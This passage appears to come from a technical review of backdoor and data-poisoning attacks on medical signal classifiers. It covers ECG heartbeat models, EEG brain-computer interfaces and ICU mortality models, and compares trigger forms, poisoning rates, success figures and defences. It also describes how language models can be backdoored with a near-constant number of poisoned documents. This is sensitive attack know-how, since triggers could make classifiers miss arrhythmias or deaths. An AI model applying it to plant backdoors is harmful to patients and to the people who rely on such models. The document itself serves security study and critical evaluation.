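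The number of poisoned recordings may matter more than their share of the corpus, so adding clean data may protect the model less than one might expect. Another 100,000 clean recordings would reduce the 500 poisoned ones to 0.25% of the corpus, but the new recordings would not contain the ripple, so they would not directly train the model out of the exception.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly the same as the model and its training data grow. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, using more clean text for the larger ones. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every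 model size with 250, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

When Souly and colleagues adapted existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data, even as the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

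The number of poisoned samples needed varies, however. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned samples gave an average success rate of 91% in a text classification task. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found that the number mattered rather than the share, but models never learned their more complex backdoor from fewer than 750 examples. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisoned models that match images with text, the success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then leveled off.

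The trigger matters as well. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) retested image triggers that had performed poorly at a poisoning rate of 1%, and all of them became reliable at about 5%. Seddik and Seddik put this trade-off into a formula. Let π be the poisoned share of the class that the attacker wants to hide, here the tachycardias. For a given success rate, the trigger strength needed is proportional to:

π^(−1/2) if the model uses fixed features

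π^(−1/4) if the model learns its own features, as modern networks do

With one hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case but only about three times as strong in the second. Seddik and Seddik propose this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed in language models. It explains only part of that result, because the formula still requires a stronger trigger as the poisoned share shrinks, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) also leaves the question open, citing an analysis of image networks in which the required amount of poison lies anywhere between a constant and a fixed share of the training set.

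### A threshold in DNA models

In the genetic study by Koilakos and colleagues, a backdoor's success seems to depend on the share of examples that are poisoned. Besides flipping labels, they planted backdoors in two models that learn to continue DNA sequences. In the poisoned examples, a fixed artificial sequence followed a short trigger sequence. They tried three triggers in each model, and none had a detectable effect until about 0.35% of the examples seen so far were poisoned. For five of the six combinations of model and trigger, the success rate then rose rapidly and levelled off at a high value by about 1%. In one case, it rose from 2% at a share of 0.35% to 100% at 0.69%.

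Each curve comes from a single training run in which the researchers added poison at an increasing rate and tested the model along the way. The share of poisoned examples, their number and the amount of training all rose together, so these figures don't show that the share is what matters. Koilakos and colleagues also point out that the effect of poison added late has less time to fade, so they regard their thresholds as lower bounds.

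Their later experiment gave a different threshold. When they adapted a larger, already trained DNA model with 50,000 examples, poisoning about 500 of them (1%) had no effect. The attack's success rate reached 12% with 860 poisoned examples and 76% with 1,720.

The sixth combination never worked, even with roughly 27,000 poisoned examples, over a hundred times the number that sufficed in the language models. That model reads DNA in blocks of six letters, and the trigger ended in one of the most common blocks, which occurred about 31 million times in the training data. The block's usual continuations were so much more common than the poisoned one that the model didn't learn the backdoor. How often clean data contains something similar to the trigger can matter more than the share or number of poisoned examples.

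### Why the threshold for ECGs remains open

The two results give similar figures for a small ECG collection. In PTB-XL, which has 21,799 recordings, 0.35% to 1% is 76 to 218 recordings, and Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents. In the 10.8 million recordings used to train ECGFounder, the same shares are 37,800 to 108,000 recordings. If the number needed were also nearly constant for ECGs, an attacker would need only a tiny fraction of that, and a single small hospital could supply it.

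Neither study shows which of these possibilities is right for ECG classifiers. Both used models that generate long sequences of discrete symbols, whereas an ECG classifier takes a continuous signal as input and the attacker wants to change only one output, which may take fewer poisoned examples. ECG classifiers also usually go through their training data many times, so each poisoned recording influences them repeatedly. But real ECGs are full of hum, drift and muscle noise. If a trigger resembles such noise, thousands of correctly labelled tachycardias may contain something similar and counteract the poisoned examples, much as happened with the common DNA block.

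The poisoning rates in published heartbeat and EEG experiments are more direct evidence, but researchers can't tell from a dataset of one size what would happen in a much larger one. To find out, they would have to vary the numbers of poisoned and clean recordings separately while keeping the trigger the same.

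## Experiments with triggers in heartbeat classifiers

Most of what researchers know about backdoors in ECG models comes from two experiments. In 2020, one team altered a trained network without changing its training data. In 2022, another team poisoned a tenth of a heartbeat dataset but did not test a smaller share. So neither experiment shows how few poisoned recordings would be enough to create a backdoor.

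### A tampered network that reads abnormal beats as normal

In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who tampers with a pretrained network that other people download and adapt. They assume the attacker has the network's weights but not its training data, which they consider realistic because medical training data is scarce.

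The trigger was a short stretch of signal that strongly activated a few of the network's internal units. Wang's team then adjusted part of the network so that it classified a beat as normal when those units were active. The units stayed inactive on beats without the trigger, so the change had little effect on those beats.

The team used about 100,000 heartbeats in five classes, from 44 of the 48 recordings in the MIT-BIH database. It attacked a two-dimensional network, which received each beat as a picture of its curve, and a one-dimensional network, which received the measured voltages.

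| Network | Attack success, first test set | Attack success, second test set | Clean accuracy | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 91.3% | 98.4% | 90.8% | 1.5 points |
| Two-dimensional | 94.7% | 99.8% | 78.2% | 2.8 points |

Wang and colleagues drew both ECG sets from the MIT-BIH data, with 80% in the first set and 20% in the second. They call the second set "external", as they do in their face-recognition experiment, where it came from a separate collection. Because the ECG sets share a source, the 98.4% is no evidence that the trigger would work on recordings from another hospital or device.

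The training and test data also share patients. The one-dimensional network learned from 245 shared beats, taken from 20 of the 44 recordings, and from the first five minutes of each patient's own recording. The team describes the other 24 recordings as completely new to the classifier, but they were excluded only from the shared beats.

The clean accuracy is hard to interpret too. About nine in ten MIT-BIH beats belong to the "normal" class in this five-class scheme, so a program that called every beat normal would be about 90% accurate. An accuracy of 90.8% could therefore go with good or very poor sensitivity, which the paper does not report. Without that figure, readers can't tell how many of the beats counted as successful attacks the network would have missed with no trigger present.

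### Pruning and an input check

Wang and colleagues also tested common defences against the attack, but only on the two-dimensional ECG network. One was pruning, which deletes units that respond little to clean data, because the backdoor may depend on them. Another checked inputs with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs. It rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large mismatch between an input and its rebuilt version suggests that something has been added.

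Both defences helped against an attacker who had not prepared for them. The input check left attack success rates of 45.4% and 33.8% on the two test sets, while pruning and retraining left 38.2% and 58.4%. Against an attacker who had planned for all the defences, the success rates were 93.3% and 97.5%. The same two figures appear for each defence, so it is unclear whether the team measured the prepared attack separately against each one.

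A further test varied the amount of pruning. To reduce the prepared attack's success from 93.3% to 40%, the defender had to prune so much of the network that clean accuracy also fell below 40%, too low for any hospital to use the classifier.

The input check worked much better on photographs of faces, where the unprepared attack's success rate was zero on both test sets. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise in signals such as ECGs, which may help mask the trigger. This is plausible, because a check that uses an autoencoder trained on noisy heartbeats can't flag every small mismatch. But the face and ECG tests also used different networks, autoencoders and triggers, and the team did not vary the noise to see whether it was responsible.

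### Poisoned heartbeats from one patient

The second experiment is closer to the threat of a tampered ECG collection. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, poisoned 13 datasets of signals, including ECG5000, and trained three types of network on each. (The same group wrote the 2024 paper on how early models learn triggers.)

The target label was the first class in every dataset. The paper doesn't name the beat type, but class 1 in the usual numbering of ECG5000 is "normal", which makes up 58.4% of the beats. The attack on ECG5000 therefore made abnormal beats look normal, the kind of error that leads to missed arrhythmias.

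The attacker chose the 10% of training beats to poison at random, so more than half of them were probably normal already and kept their correct label. The team used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth in each of ten rounds. Each training set held about 4,500 beats, of which 450 were poisoned and only around 190 had a wrong label.

Jiang and colleagues compared simple triggers with more elaborate ones. The fixed patches were abrupt jumps between the signal's highest and lowest values, placed either at the start or over its peaks and troughs. The mains-hum pattern imitated power-supply interference along the whole recording. For the fitted patterns, a second network produced a different small addition for each recording. The ranges below cover the results for the three types of network on ECG5000.

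| Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, untampered data | – | 93.9–94.6% |
| Fixed patch at the start | 55.2–56.1% | 86.9–88.9% |
| Fixed patch over peaks or troughs | 54.7–55.9% | 85.0–85.2% |
| Mains hum | 74.7–76.2% | 88.5–89.8% |
| Fitted pattern, victim trains the model | 84.1–89.0% | 89.0–89.5% |
| Fitted pattern, attacker trains the model | 99.5–100% | 92.0–92.7% |

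The fixed patches probably had a weak effect, even though their success rates are close to the share of normal beats. If the team had counted all test beats, a trigger that did nothing would have scored close to 58%, because correctly recognised normal beats would have counted as successes. But the team seems to have left out the normal beats. When they tried to repair one of these models, the patch's success rate fell to zero while clean accuracy rose slightly, which could not have happened if those beats had been counted.

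Jiang and colleagues think that abrupt patches fail because a heartbeat has few values and its natural peaks mask them. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the failure to a mismatch between the trigger's frequencies and those the network is sensitive to.

### What the fitted patterns cost the attacker

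The near-perfect results require the attacker to control the whole training process. The attacker can then alternate between training the pattern-making network and the classifier, so that each adapts to the other. When the victim trains the classifier, the patterns are already fixed and the classifier learns them less well.

Even the 84% to 89% may be higher than a real victim would see. The team stopped training when attack success and clean accuracy were at their best on held-out data. A hospital that doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so it would stop at some other point. It is also unclear from the paper whether the team used the same held-out beats to choose the stopping point and to compute the final scores.

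The victim might also notice the damage, because clean accuracy fell by about five points when the victim trained on beats with fitted patterns. If all of that loss came from abnormal beats newly misclassified as normal, sensitivity to abnormal beats would have fallen by about 12 points, even without the trigger. The paper gives no results by class, so the actual drop in sensitivity could be smaller.

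Fitted patterns also lose one advantage of a backdoor, that the attacker doesn't need to compute anything during the attack. The attacker would have to intercept the recording, run it through the network that generates the pattern, and pass on the result.

However, the attacker may not need the victim's data to build the pattern-making network. Jiang and colleagues trained one on ten other datasets and used it to poison ECG5000. The success rate was 82.2% to 87.5%, at most two percentage points lower than with a network made for ECG5000.

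Fitted patterns had less of an advantage over mains hum on a second heart dataset, called ECG, which has 200 short two-lead recordings. Mains hum succeeded 77.4% to 80.1% of the time, and fitted patterns succeeded 80.5% to 83.7% of the time when the victim trained the model. In a dataset this small, the gap of two to four points amounts to a handful of recordings.

### Later papers report different figures

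Later results for the same attacks vary widely. Jiang and colleagues repeated the fitted-pattern attack in a 2024 paper, again with a 10% poisoning rate and the victim training the model. They reported a success rate of 98.7% on ECG5000, compared with 86.2% for the same family of network in 2022.

The two papers may have used different versions of ECG5000. The 2024 paper lists it among datasets with several channels, although the original has one, and its untampered model reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 93.9% in the earlier paper. This can't fully explain the higher attack success rate, which also rose from 78.9% to 97.7% on a dataset of spoken digits and from 76.7% to 94.1% on one of hand gestures. The later networks may have learned the patterns better.

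The 2024 paper also tested two versions of another attack, TimeTrojan, on its ECG5000 data. They succeeded 76.1% and 98.2% of the time, but accuracy on clean data fell from 99.6% to 88.2% and 86.4%, respectively. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would have good reason to investigate such a large shortfall.

Even the ranking of simple triggers changes. Dong and colleagues, who altered already trained models without the original training data, used the same general types of trigger on ECG5000. Their fixed patch succeeded 72.1% to 100% of the time, depending on the network. Mains hum succeeded 3.7% to 100% of the time, but both 100% results came from the broken model mentioned earlier. That model's clean accuracy of 58.4% matches the share of normal beats, so it was almost certainly labelling every beat normal. Without those two results, the highest success rate for mains hum was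 74.6%.

Dong's team also used ECG200, another small heartbeat dataset, where the fixed patch succeeded between 54.7% and 100% of the time. Success rates on ECG200 appear to be based on only 64 test beats, so one beat changes a rate by 1.6 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that fixed patches hardly work in signals, though they did not test ECGs. On recordings of household electricity use, their fixed patch succeeded 86.4% of the time on average across five networks, while Jiang's team had reported about 47% on the same dataset in 2022. The two studies used different training and different patches, with Huang's team replacing a segment of the signal with random noise. On EEG recordings of people with open or closed eyes, the success rate of Huang's patch ranged from 50% to 100%, and in the worst case clean accuracy also fell to 50%, no better than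 guessing.

Huang's team came closer to reproducing the result for attackers who control the training. Their rerun of the fitted-pattern attack on the electricity data averaged a 98.6% success rate, compared with Jiang's 99.4% to 100%. On one of the five networks, though, clean accuracy fell from 60.5% to 29.2%.

Based on these papers, an attacker can probably backdoor a small heartbeat classifier. The papers do not establish a typical success rate for any trigger, because the results depend heavily on the network, on who trains it, and on details of the trigger, which can differ between papers that use the same name for it.

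### From single beats to patients

Because all of ECG5000 comes from one person, the model is trained and tested on the same patient. This could bias the results in either direction. The model may learn the trigger easily because nothing else in the poisoned beats is new. It may also classify abnormal beats so confidently that the trigger can't change its output. Only a test on new patients would show which effect is stronger.

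A trigger's success rate on single beats can also differ from the rate at which it causes missed arrhythmias. Suppose a monitor classifies each beat separately and sounds an alarm after three ventricular beats in a row, and a patient has a run of ten such beats, all of which the classifier would recognise without the trigger. If the trigger hides each beat with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the alarm sounds in fewer than 1% of such runs. At 55%, the alarm still sounds in about 41%. In reality, the beats in a run look alike, so the trigger would tend to hide all of them or none.

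Experiments on classifiers that process one beat at a time also do not test whether a trigger can hide atrial fibrillation. To do so, the trigger would have to override a pattern spread over the whole recording.

The poisoning rate also makes it hard to apply the results to larger collections. A tenth of PTB-XL is about 2,180 recordings, but a tenth of the data behind ECGFounder is more than a million, which a single small hospital could not supply. An attacker might need fewer, since Jiang's team did not look for the smallest rate that worked.

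All these experiments also add the trigger to a finished digital signal, so they don't test whether the electrode, recorder and filters normally used for an ECG would weaken or distort it. For example, a mains hum trigger could be weakened by notch filters, which are designed to remove that hum.

### Twelve leads, federated training and encoders

Searches of preprint archives, PubMed and the web in 2026 found no backdoor experiments on twelve-lead rhythm recordings, federated ECG training or pretrained ECG encoders. Such work may exist but be hard to find, though reviews of the field don't mention any either. *BadTime* lists seven backdoor attacks on time-series classifiers, including those of Jiang, Dong and Huang. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defending forecasting models, cites only three studies of such attacks.

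Twelve-lead recordings could be easier or harder to attack than single beats. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weakness of fixed triggers partly to the small number of values in a signal. A ten-second, twelve-lead ECG at 500 Hz has over 400 times as many values as a beat in ECG5000, so their explanation suggests that it would be easier to attack. But their results offer little support for this. On a motion dataset with 1,092 values per recording, the fixed patch at the start succeeded only about 45% of the time, less often than on ECG5000.

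All the heartbeat classifiers in these experiments output a single class, whereas twelve-lead models are often multi-label. In a multi-label model, the trigger would have to turn off "atrial fibrillation" as well as turn on "normal". Nobody appears to have measured whether a network learns to do both as readily as it learns to switch a single class.

In federated training, the attacker's influence would also depend on how much weight the server gives to each hospital. The heartbeat experiments don't test this, because in each one a single party holds all the training data.

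The experiment by Wang and colleagues is the closest to an attack on a shared ECG encoder. In one comparison, their attack worked better when they changed only the layers a user copies from the pretrained network than when they also changed the user's own classifier. If that holds for ECG encoders, a supplier could plant a backdoor without access to the hospital's model. But they don't say what type of data they used in the comparison, and their ECG networks learned from a few dozen recordings, not millions.

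Some encoders learn without diagnoses, so an attacker who supplies their training data has no labels to change. *DEFUSE* (2026) proposes a way to detect triggers in the inputs to such encoders and treats poisoned unlabelled data as a common attack scenario, but it deals with images. Bagley and colleagues describe attacks on publicly shared EEG models, such as the large pretrained network LaBraM, as a growing and "currently unaddressed" risk.

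## The forms a trigger can take in a medical signal

The heartbeat experiments used abrupt patches, mains hum and patterns fitted to each beat. Researchers have tried a wider range of triggers on EEGs and hospital records. A trigger's form determines where an attacker needs access and which networks learn it easily.

Someone near the patient can add an interfering voltage at the electrodes, but most other changes to the signal require access to the recorder's software or the stored file.

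| Form | What it does | Where it can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Added waveform | Adds the same shape to every recording | Electrodes, recorder or file |
| Frequency change | Strengthens or weakens only some frequencies | Recorder's software or file |
| Channel-mixing filter | Blends a little of each channel into the others | Recorder's software or file |
| Fitted pattern | Adds a different small pattern to each recording | File, once the recording exists |
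| Missing-value pattern | Changes which measurements are present | Patient's record |

Most of the EEG experiments involve brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device through brain signals. In these experiments, the target label might be "right-hand movement" instead of "normal". They show how well networks learn triggers in EEGs, but not how often a trigger would hide a seizure.

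### Pulses added to an EEG

Meng and colleagues were the first to plant a backdoor in an EEG classifier, in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020). Their trigger was a narrow period pulse, a short rectangular jump in voltage that repeats at a fixed interval.

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that poisoned ECG5000, used the same kind of pulse in *Active Poisoning*, at a poisoning rate of 5%. For each person in four datasets of 7 to 16 people, they trained classifiers on everyone else in the dataset, then tested the trigger on that person. None of the heartbeat experiments tested a trigger only on people left out of training.

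The team compared random poisoning with six ways of choosing which recordings to poison. The most successful methods favoured recordings that an untampered model classifies confidently. To fit a wrong label on such a recording, the network must weight the trigger more heavily than strong evidence for the correct label, so the trigger should also outweigh weaker evidence. The table gives success rates averaged over the four datasets.

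| Network | Untampered | Poisoned at random | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 1.8% | 82.8% | 92.7% |
| DeepCNN | 0.7% | 68.1% | 89.0% |
| ShallowCNN | 5.0% | 27.0% | 62.3% |

The low rates for untampered networks show that the pulse does little by itself. The team counted only recordings that the network classified correctly without the pulse, so ordinary errors do not inflate the figures. The advantage of choosing recordings carefully gradually disappeared as the poisoning rate rose towards 10%.

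The attack's success rate depended heavily on the network. In one dataset of imagined hand movements, poisoning a random 5% of the training data, about 58 recordings, gave a success rate of 96.6% against EEGNet, a compact network designed for EEGs, but only 5.0% against ShallowCNN. Jiang, Meng and colleagues suspect that ShallowCNN has too little capacity to learn the trigger. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because even logistic regression learned fixed triggers in images. The trigger's shape also mattered. On another dataset, the attack on ShallowCNN succeeded 31.8% of the time with the pulse and 65.3% with a sine wave.

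On signals without the trigger, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was around 67% with or without poisoning, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A trigger may easily change the output of classifiers this uncertain. It might work less well on a model that recognises ventricular tachycardia with 99% confidence.

The researchers argue that an attacker could inject the pulse while the EEG is being recorded, because the pulse resembles common interference. It also worked when it started at a random moment, so the attacker would not need precise timing. In the experiments, however, the researchers added the pulse to existing recordings.

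### Filters that mix channels

A channel-mixing filter brings in nothing from outside the recording. It replaces each channel with a weighted sum of all the channels. If x is the list of voltages at one instant and W is a fixed table of weights, the altered voltages are:

x′ = Wx

A trigger can also be a slight mixing of channels. With two channels, the new first channel might be 97% of the old first channel plus 3% of the second. The network then has to learn an unusual relationship between channels instead of a shape in time. Ordinary EEG software also mixes channels, for instance when it subtracts the average of all electrodes from each one, so mixing alone is not suspicious.

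*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) tested such filters on three datasets from different kinds of brain-computer interface and described the attack as effective and very easy to implement. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Professor X*, point out that the attacker must control the model's training, which someone who only contributes data can't do.

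A mixing filter should be easier to detect in a standard twelve-lead ECG. The recorder calculates the six limb leads from the same few electrodes, so fixed equations link them. For example, lead I plus lead III should equal lead II at every moment. A filter that mixes leads arbitrarily breaks these equations, and so does a pulse added to only one limb lead. A program can check the equations in every twelve-lead recording, but not in one from a single-lead monitor.

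### Changes confined to some frequencies

Any recording of fixed length is equal to a sum of sine waves with different frequencies. The Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave is (its amplitude) and where in its cycle it starts (its phase). For a recording with N values x(0) to x(N − 1), the formula is:

X(k) = sum over t of x(t) × e^(−2πikt/N)

Here k is the number of complete cycles that fit into the recording. X(k) is a complex number whose size gives the amplitude and whose angle gives the phase. In a ten-second ECG, k = 12 corresponds to 1.2 Hz, or a steady 72 beats a minute. Broad waves such as the T wave consist mostly of low frequencies, while the sharp QRS complex also contains higher ones. The transform loses no information, so software can change some amplitudes and then rebuild the recording.

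A change at a single frequency spreads over the whole recording, as mains hum does, while a brief event spreads over many frequencies. Liu and colleagues report that narrow pulses significantly change the frequency content of an EEG. A defender may therefore find something odd in a recording's frequencies even when the trace looks normal.

Liu's team designed a frequency trigger that avoids such unnatural content. They take a real EEG from the target class and shift some of the amplitudes in other recordings towards it. The attack is a form of clean-label poisoning, which matters for conditions that specialists can recognise by eye. Liu's team notes that seizures produce spikes and sharp waves, which would look wrong under a "normal" label.

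The attacker in this scenario only contributes training data, but first has to train trial models to find out which electrodes and frequencies work. There are about 4.65 × 10^17 ways to choose half of 62 electrodes alone, so the team used a learning algorithm for the search. They report that the attack worked on three common EEG tasks and still worked after several common preprocessing steps.

Part of the effect could come from the altered signal itself. The trigger is derived from a real recording of the target class, so adding it to a patient's EEG may make even an untampered model more likely to predict that class. To separate this from the backdoor's effect, researchers would have to run the same altered recordings through a model trained on clean data.

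*Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also combines a frequency trigger with a choice of electrodes. It reports an average success rate of 97.1% and a clean accuracy of 85.2% on public datasets from brain-computer interface competitions.

### Patterns fitted to each recording

*Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022) introduced TimeTrojan, an early method for computing triggers for signals. It searches for a trigger by balancing several aims. In tests with six datasets and six types of classifier, it had a 100% success rate in most cases without affecting clean accuracy. In the later heartbeat tests, however, clean accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points.

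TimeTrojan is also slow. Huang and colleagues found that it took about 34 hours to process 352 recordings of hand gestures, while their own method, FreqBack, took 19 seconds. FreqBack fits a pattern to each recording and concentrates it in the frequencies the network responds to most. The attacker must control the whole training process, as a hired trainer or model supplier would.

None of the eight datasets used to test FreqBack contains ECGs. The only brain recordings are EEGs of people with their eyes open or closed; the dataset called "Epilepsy" holds accelerometer recordings of four activities. On the EEGs, FreqBack's success rate averaged 99.0% across five networks, and clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 96.0% for untampered networks.

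The EEG result is little evidence that choosing frequencies helps, because a standard fitted pattern that ignored them did about as well. It succeeded 98.8% of the time, with the same clean accuracy. The published percentages move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests a test set of about 80 recordings, so the difference in success rate is less than one recording per network. Choosing frequencies seems to have mattered more for movement data. On gestures, the standard pattern succeeded 62.0% of the time, compared with 91.1% for FreqBack. On "Epilepsy", it succeeded 79.6% of the time, compared with 94.2% for FreqBack.

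### Which frequencies a network responds to

To find out which frequencies matter to a network, Huang and colleagues added a weak wave of one frequency to each recording and measured how much the network's loss rose. They repeated this for every frequency. If u(k) is a wave of frequency k and a is its strength, the network's sensitivity to that frequency is:

S(k) = average of [ℓ(f(x + a × u(k)), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)]

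The result depended strongly on the type of network. Recurrent networks, which read a signal step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps, responded more to low frequencies. Middle and high frequencies had more effect on convolutional networks, which slide short pattern detectors along the signal, and on a network that combines convolution with attention, a way of giving more weight to the most relevant moments.

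Huang's team thinks triggers borrowed from image research often fail in signals mainly because they change frequencies that have little effect on the target network. The team analysed three existing attacks on a recurrent network, and all three put most of their changes into middle or high frequencies, which affected that network least. The same pattern could work well on a convolutional network.

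Their results for a fixed patch of random noise support this only in part. The table shows the patch's success rates.

| Dataset | Recurrent (BiRNN) | Recurrent (LSTM) | Convolutional (CNN) | Convolutional (TCN) | Convolution with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | 28.4% | 15.9% | 98.9% | 56.8% | 23.9% |
| "Epilepsy" (activities) | 47.3% | 43.6% | 100% | 98.2% | 27.3% |
| EEG, eyes open or closed | 97.5% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 77.5% |
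| Household electricity | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 39.0% |
| Synthetic signals | 100% | 72.3% | 34.7% | 99.7% | 48.3% |

On the gesture and activity data, the patch worked much better against the convolutional networks, which fits the explanation. On the household electricity data, it worked just as well against the recurrent networks. Against the network with attention, it succeeded less than half the time on four of the five datasets, even though that network also responds to middle and high frequencies. Frequency is probably one of several factors that affect how well the patch works.

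On "Epilepsy", the patch's average success rate fell from 79.0% on the training recordings to 63.3% on new ones, while FreqBack's fell only from 97.4% to 94.2%. The networks had apparently partly memorised the patch in individual recordings instead of learning a rule that worked on others.

A defender can measure a network's sensitivity in the same way on trusted recordings, then start looking for triggers in the frequency range where it responds most. Searching only that range could miss triggers, since the electricity results show that a patch can also succeed on networks that respond most to other frequencies. The ranges would have to be measured again for an ECG model. A recording sampled at 500 Hz can contain frequencies up to 250 Hz, but an ECG filter may remove everything above 50 Hz, so what counts as a high frequency depends on the filtering.

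### Altered and missing values in hospital records

Intensive-care records are also time series, but many of their values are missing. Two studies tested attacks on models that predict in-hospital death from 17 variables recorded over the first 48 hours of intensive care. Each patient's table has 816 cells (17 variables × 48 hours), and about 57% of the cells across the dataset are empty.

Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, changed recorded values and left missing values unchanged. They matched the changes to each variable's normal behaviour, because blood pressure can fluctuate from hour to hour but a patient's height can't. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate averaged 97% across three types of model. A recurrent network was harder to attack than the two simpler models.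 The team suggests that the last few hours matter most for the prediction, so the earlier part of the trigger had little effect.

*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) used the pattern of missing measurements as the trigger. Software usually fills an empty cell in the data with the patient's previous value or a typical one. It can also produce a mask, a second table that marks each cell as measured or filled in, which developers often give the model because it improves accuracy. The trigger was a particular mask, so the attack didn't need to falsify any reading, but it did delete some real measurements and put filled-in values where there had been gaps.

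This trigger succeeded 98.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%. The simplest of the four models needed a poisoning rate of only 0.4% to reach 98% success, compared with 3% when the trigger was made of altered values. The mask is easier to learn because it is the same every time, whereas altered values can appear only in cells that contain a measurement, so their pattern varies between patients.

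Making dying patients look like survivors is the closest parallel to a missed arrhythmia. When the attack aimed to do this at a poisoning rate of 5%, the models also became worse at recognising deaths in clean records. Deaths made up only 13.5% of the training records, so the attack had relabelled more than a third of them. An attacker who wanted to hide a rare arrhythmia in a small ECG collection could face the same problem.

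Joe, Park and colleagues also tried to limit the backdoor to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. This largely worked, although the effect on hidden deaths was weaker in two of the four models. Such a backdoor would be harder to find, because a tester who tried the right mask on lighter patients might see nothing wrong.

The missing-value trigger depends on the model receiving the mask, so a developer can weaken the attack by leaving the mask out, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. A similar gap occurs in an ECG when an electrode comes loose, and software may fill it with zeros. Neither study tested whether a network could learn such gaps as a trigger.

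## Why triggers in signals are hard to notice

A faint ripple in an ECG is harder to notice than a sticker on a stop sign because it looks like any other interference. Triggers in recordings can be hard to notice for four reasons: recordings are naturally noisy, few people look at the raw training signals, a small pattern spread over time has no visible edge, and normal recordings vary a lot between patients and devices. Each reason applies to some recordings and some triggers. Together, they better explain why people miss a trigger than why software would.

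### An 11-microvolt trigger

Jiang and colleagues, who poisoned the ECG5000 heartbeats, measured the size of their fitted patterns as a root mean square (RMS), an average that ignores whether values are positive or negative. For a pattern t with N values:

RMS = √((t(1)² + … + t(N)²) / N)

On ECG5000, the trigger's RMS was 1.1% of the beat's peak-to-peak height, and 4.4% over the 1% of points with the highest values. Both figures come from the version of the attack in which the attacker also trains the model. The mains-hum trigger was much larger, at 10%.

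A beat is often about 1 mV high, so 1.1% is about 11 microvolts (µV). The equipment that digitised the MIT-BIH recordings had 11-bit resolution over a range of 10 mV, according to Moody and Mark, which gives:

10,000 µV / 2^11 = 4.9 µV per step

A trigger of this size would average a little over two steps. On ECG paper, which usually shows 1 mV as 10 mm, it would move the line by about a tenth of a millimetre.

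| Signal | Share of a 1 mV beat | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the MIT-BIH digitiser | 0.5% | 4.9 µV |
| Fitted trigger, RMS | 1.1% | 11 µV |
| Total noise in healthy volunteers (estimate, see below) | 1.0–1.4% | 10–14 µV |
| Fitted trigger, highest points | 4.4% | 44 µV |
| Mains-hum trigger | 10% | 100 µV |
| Baseline wander from breathing | about 15% | 150 µV |
| Most baseline wander in a "good" recording | just under 33% | 330 µV |

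The figure for breathing comes from *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis*. The last row is a limit from *Assessing Electrocardiogram and Respiratory Signal Quality of a Wearable Device (SensEcho)*, where one criterion for grading an ECG as good is that its baseline wanders by less than a third of the signal's amplitude.

Muscle noise is a better comparison for the trigger's size than baseline wander, because it shares frequencies with the heartbeat. The trigger looks tiny next to baseline wander, but *A Human ECG Identification System Based on Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition* notes that this slow noise, which can be several times taller than the QRS complex, lies mostly below 1 Hz, so a simple filter removes most of it.

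In *Intra-subject covariates of QT variability indices*, Řehoř, Helánová and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in recordings from 251 healthy people, combining baseline wander, mains hum and residual muscle noise into one figure. Lying down, it averaged 5.1% for men and 5.5% for women. Standing up, it averaged 6.1% for men and 6.9% for women.

These percentages are shares of the signal's RMS, while the trigger's 1.1% is a share of its height, so they can't be compared directly. An ECG is nearly flat between beats, which makes its RMS much lower than its height. If the RMS is a fifth of the height, or 200 µV for a 1 mV beat, the measured noise is about 10 to 14 µV and the trigger is about 11 µV. The trigger is then about as large as all the noise in a healthy person lying still, and larger than the muscle noise alone. Adding it would raise the total from about 10 to 15 µV, slightly more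 than standing up does. Noise can therefore hide such a trigger in a recording from someone moving about, but hides it less well in a clean resting ECG.

### Patterns without an edge

In Jiang and colleagues' example plots, the fixed patch stands out, and mains hum makes the whole trace look like a sawtooth. The fitted patterns are smooth, and signals altered with them look almost the same as the originals. The premise about edges therefore applies to fitted patterns but not to patches or pulses.

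The evidence that the triggers are invisible consists of their small RMS and a few such plots, and doesn't include a test with readers. The closest reader test, by Han's team, used adversarial examples, and the specialists did only somewhat better than guessing. They saw the original beside the altered recording, but someone checking a training set wouldn't have the original to compare.

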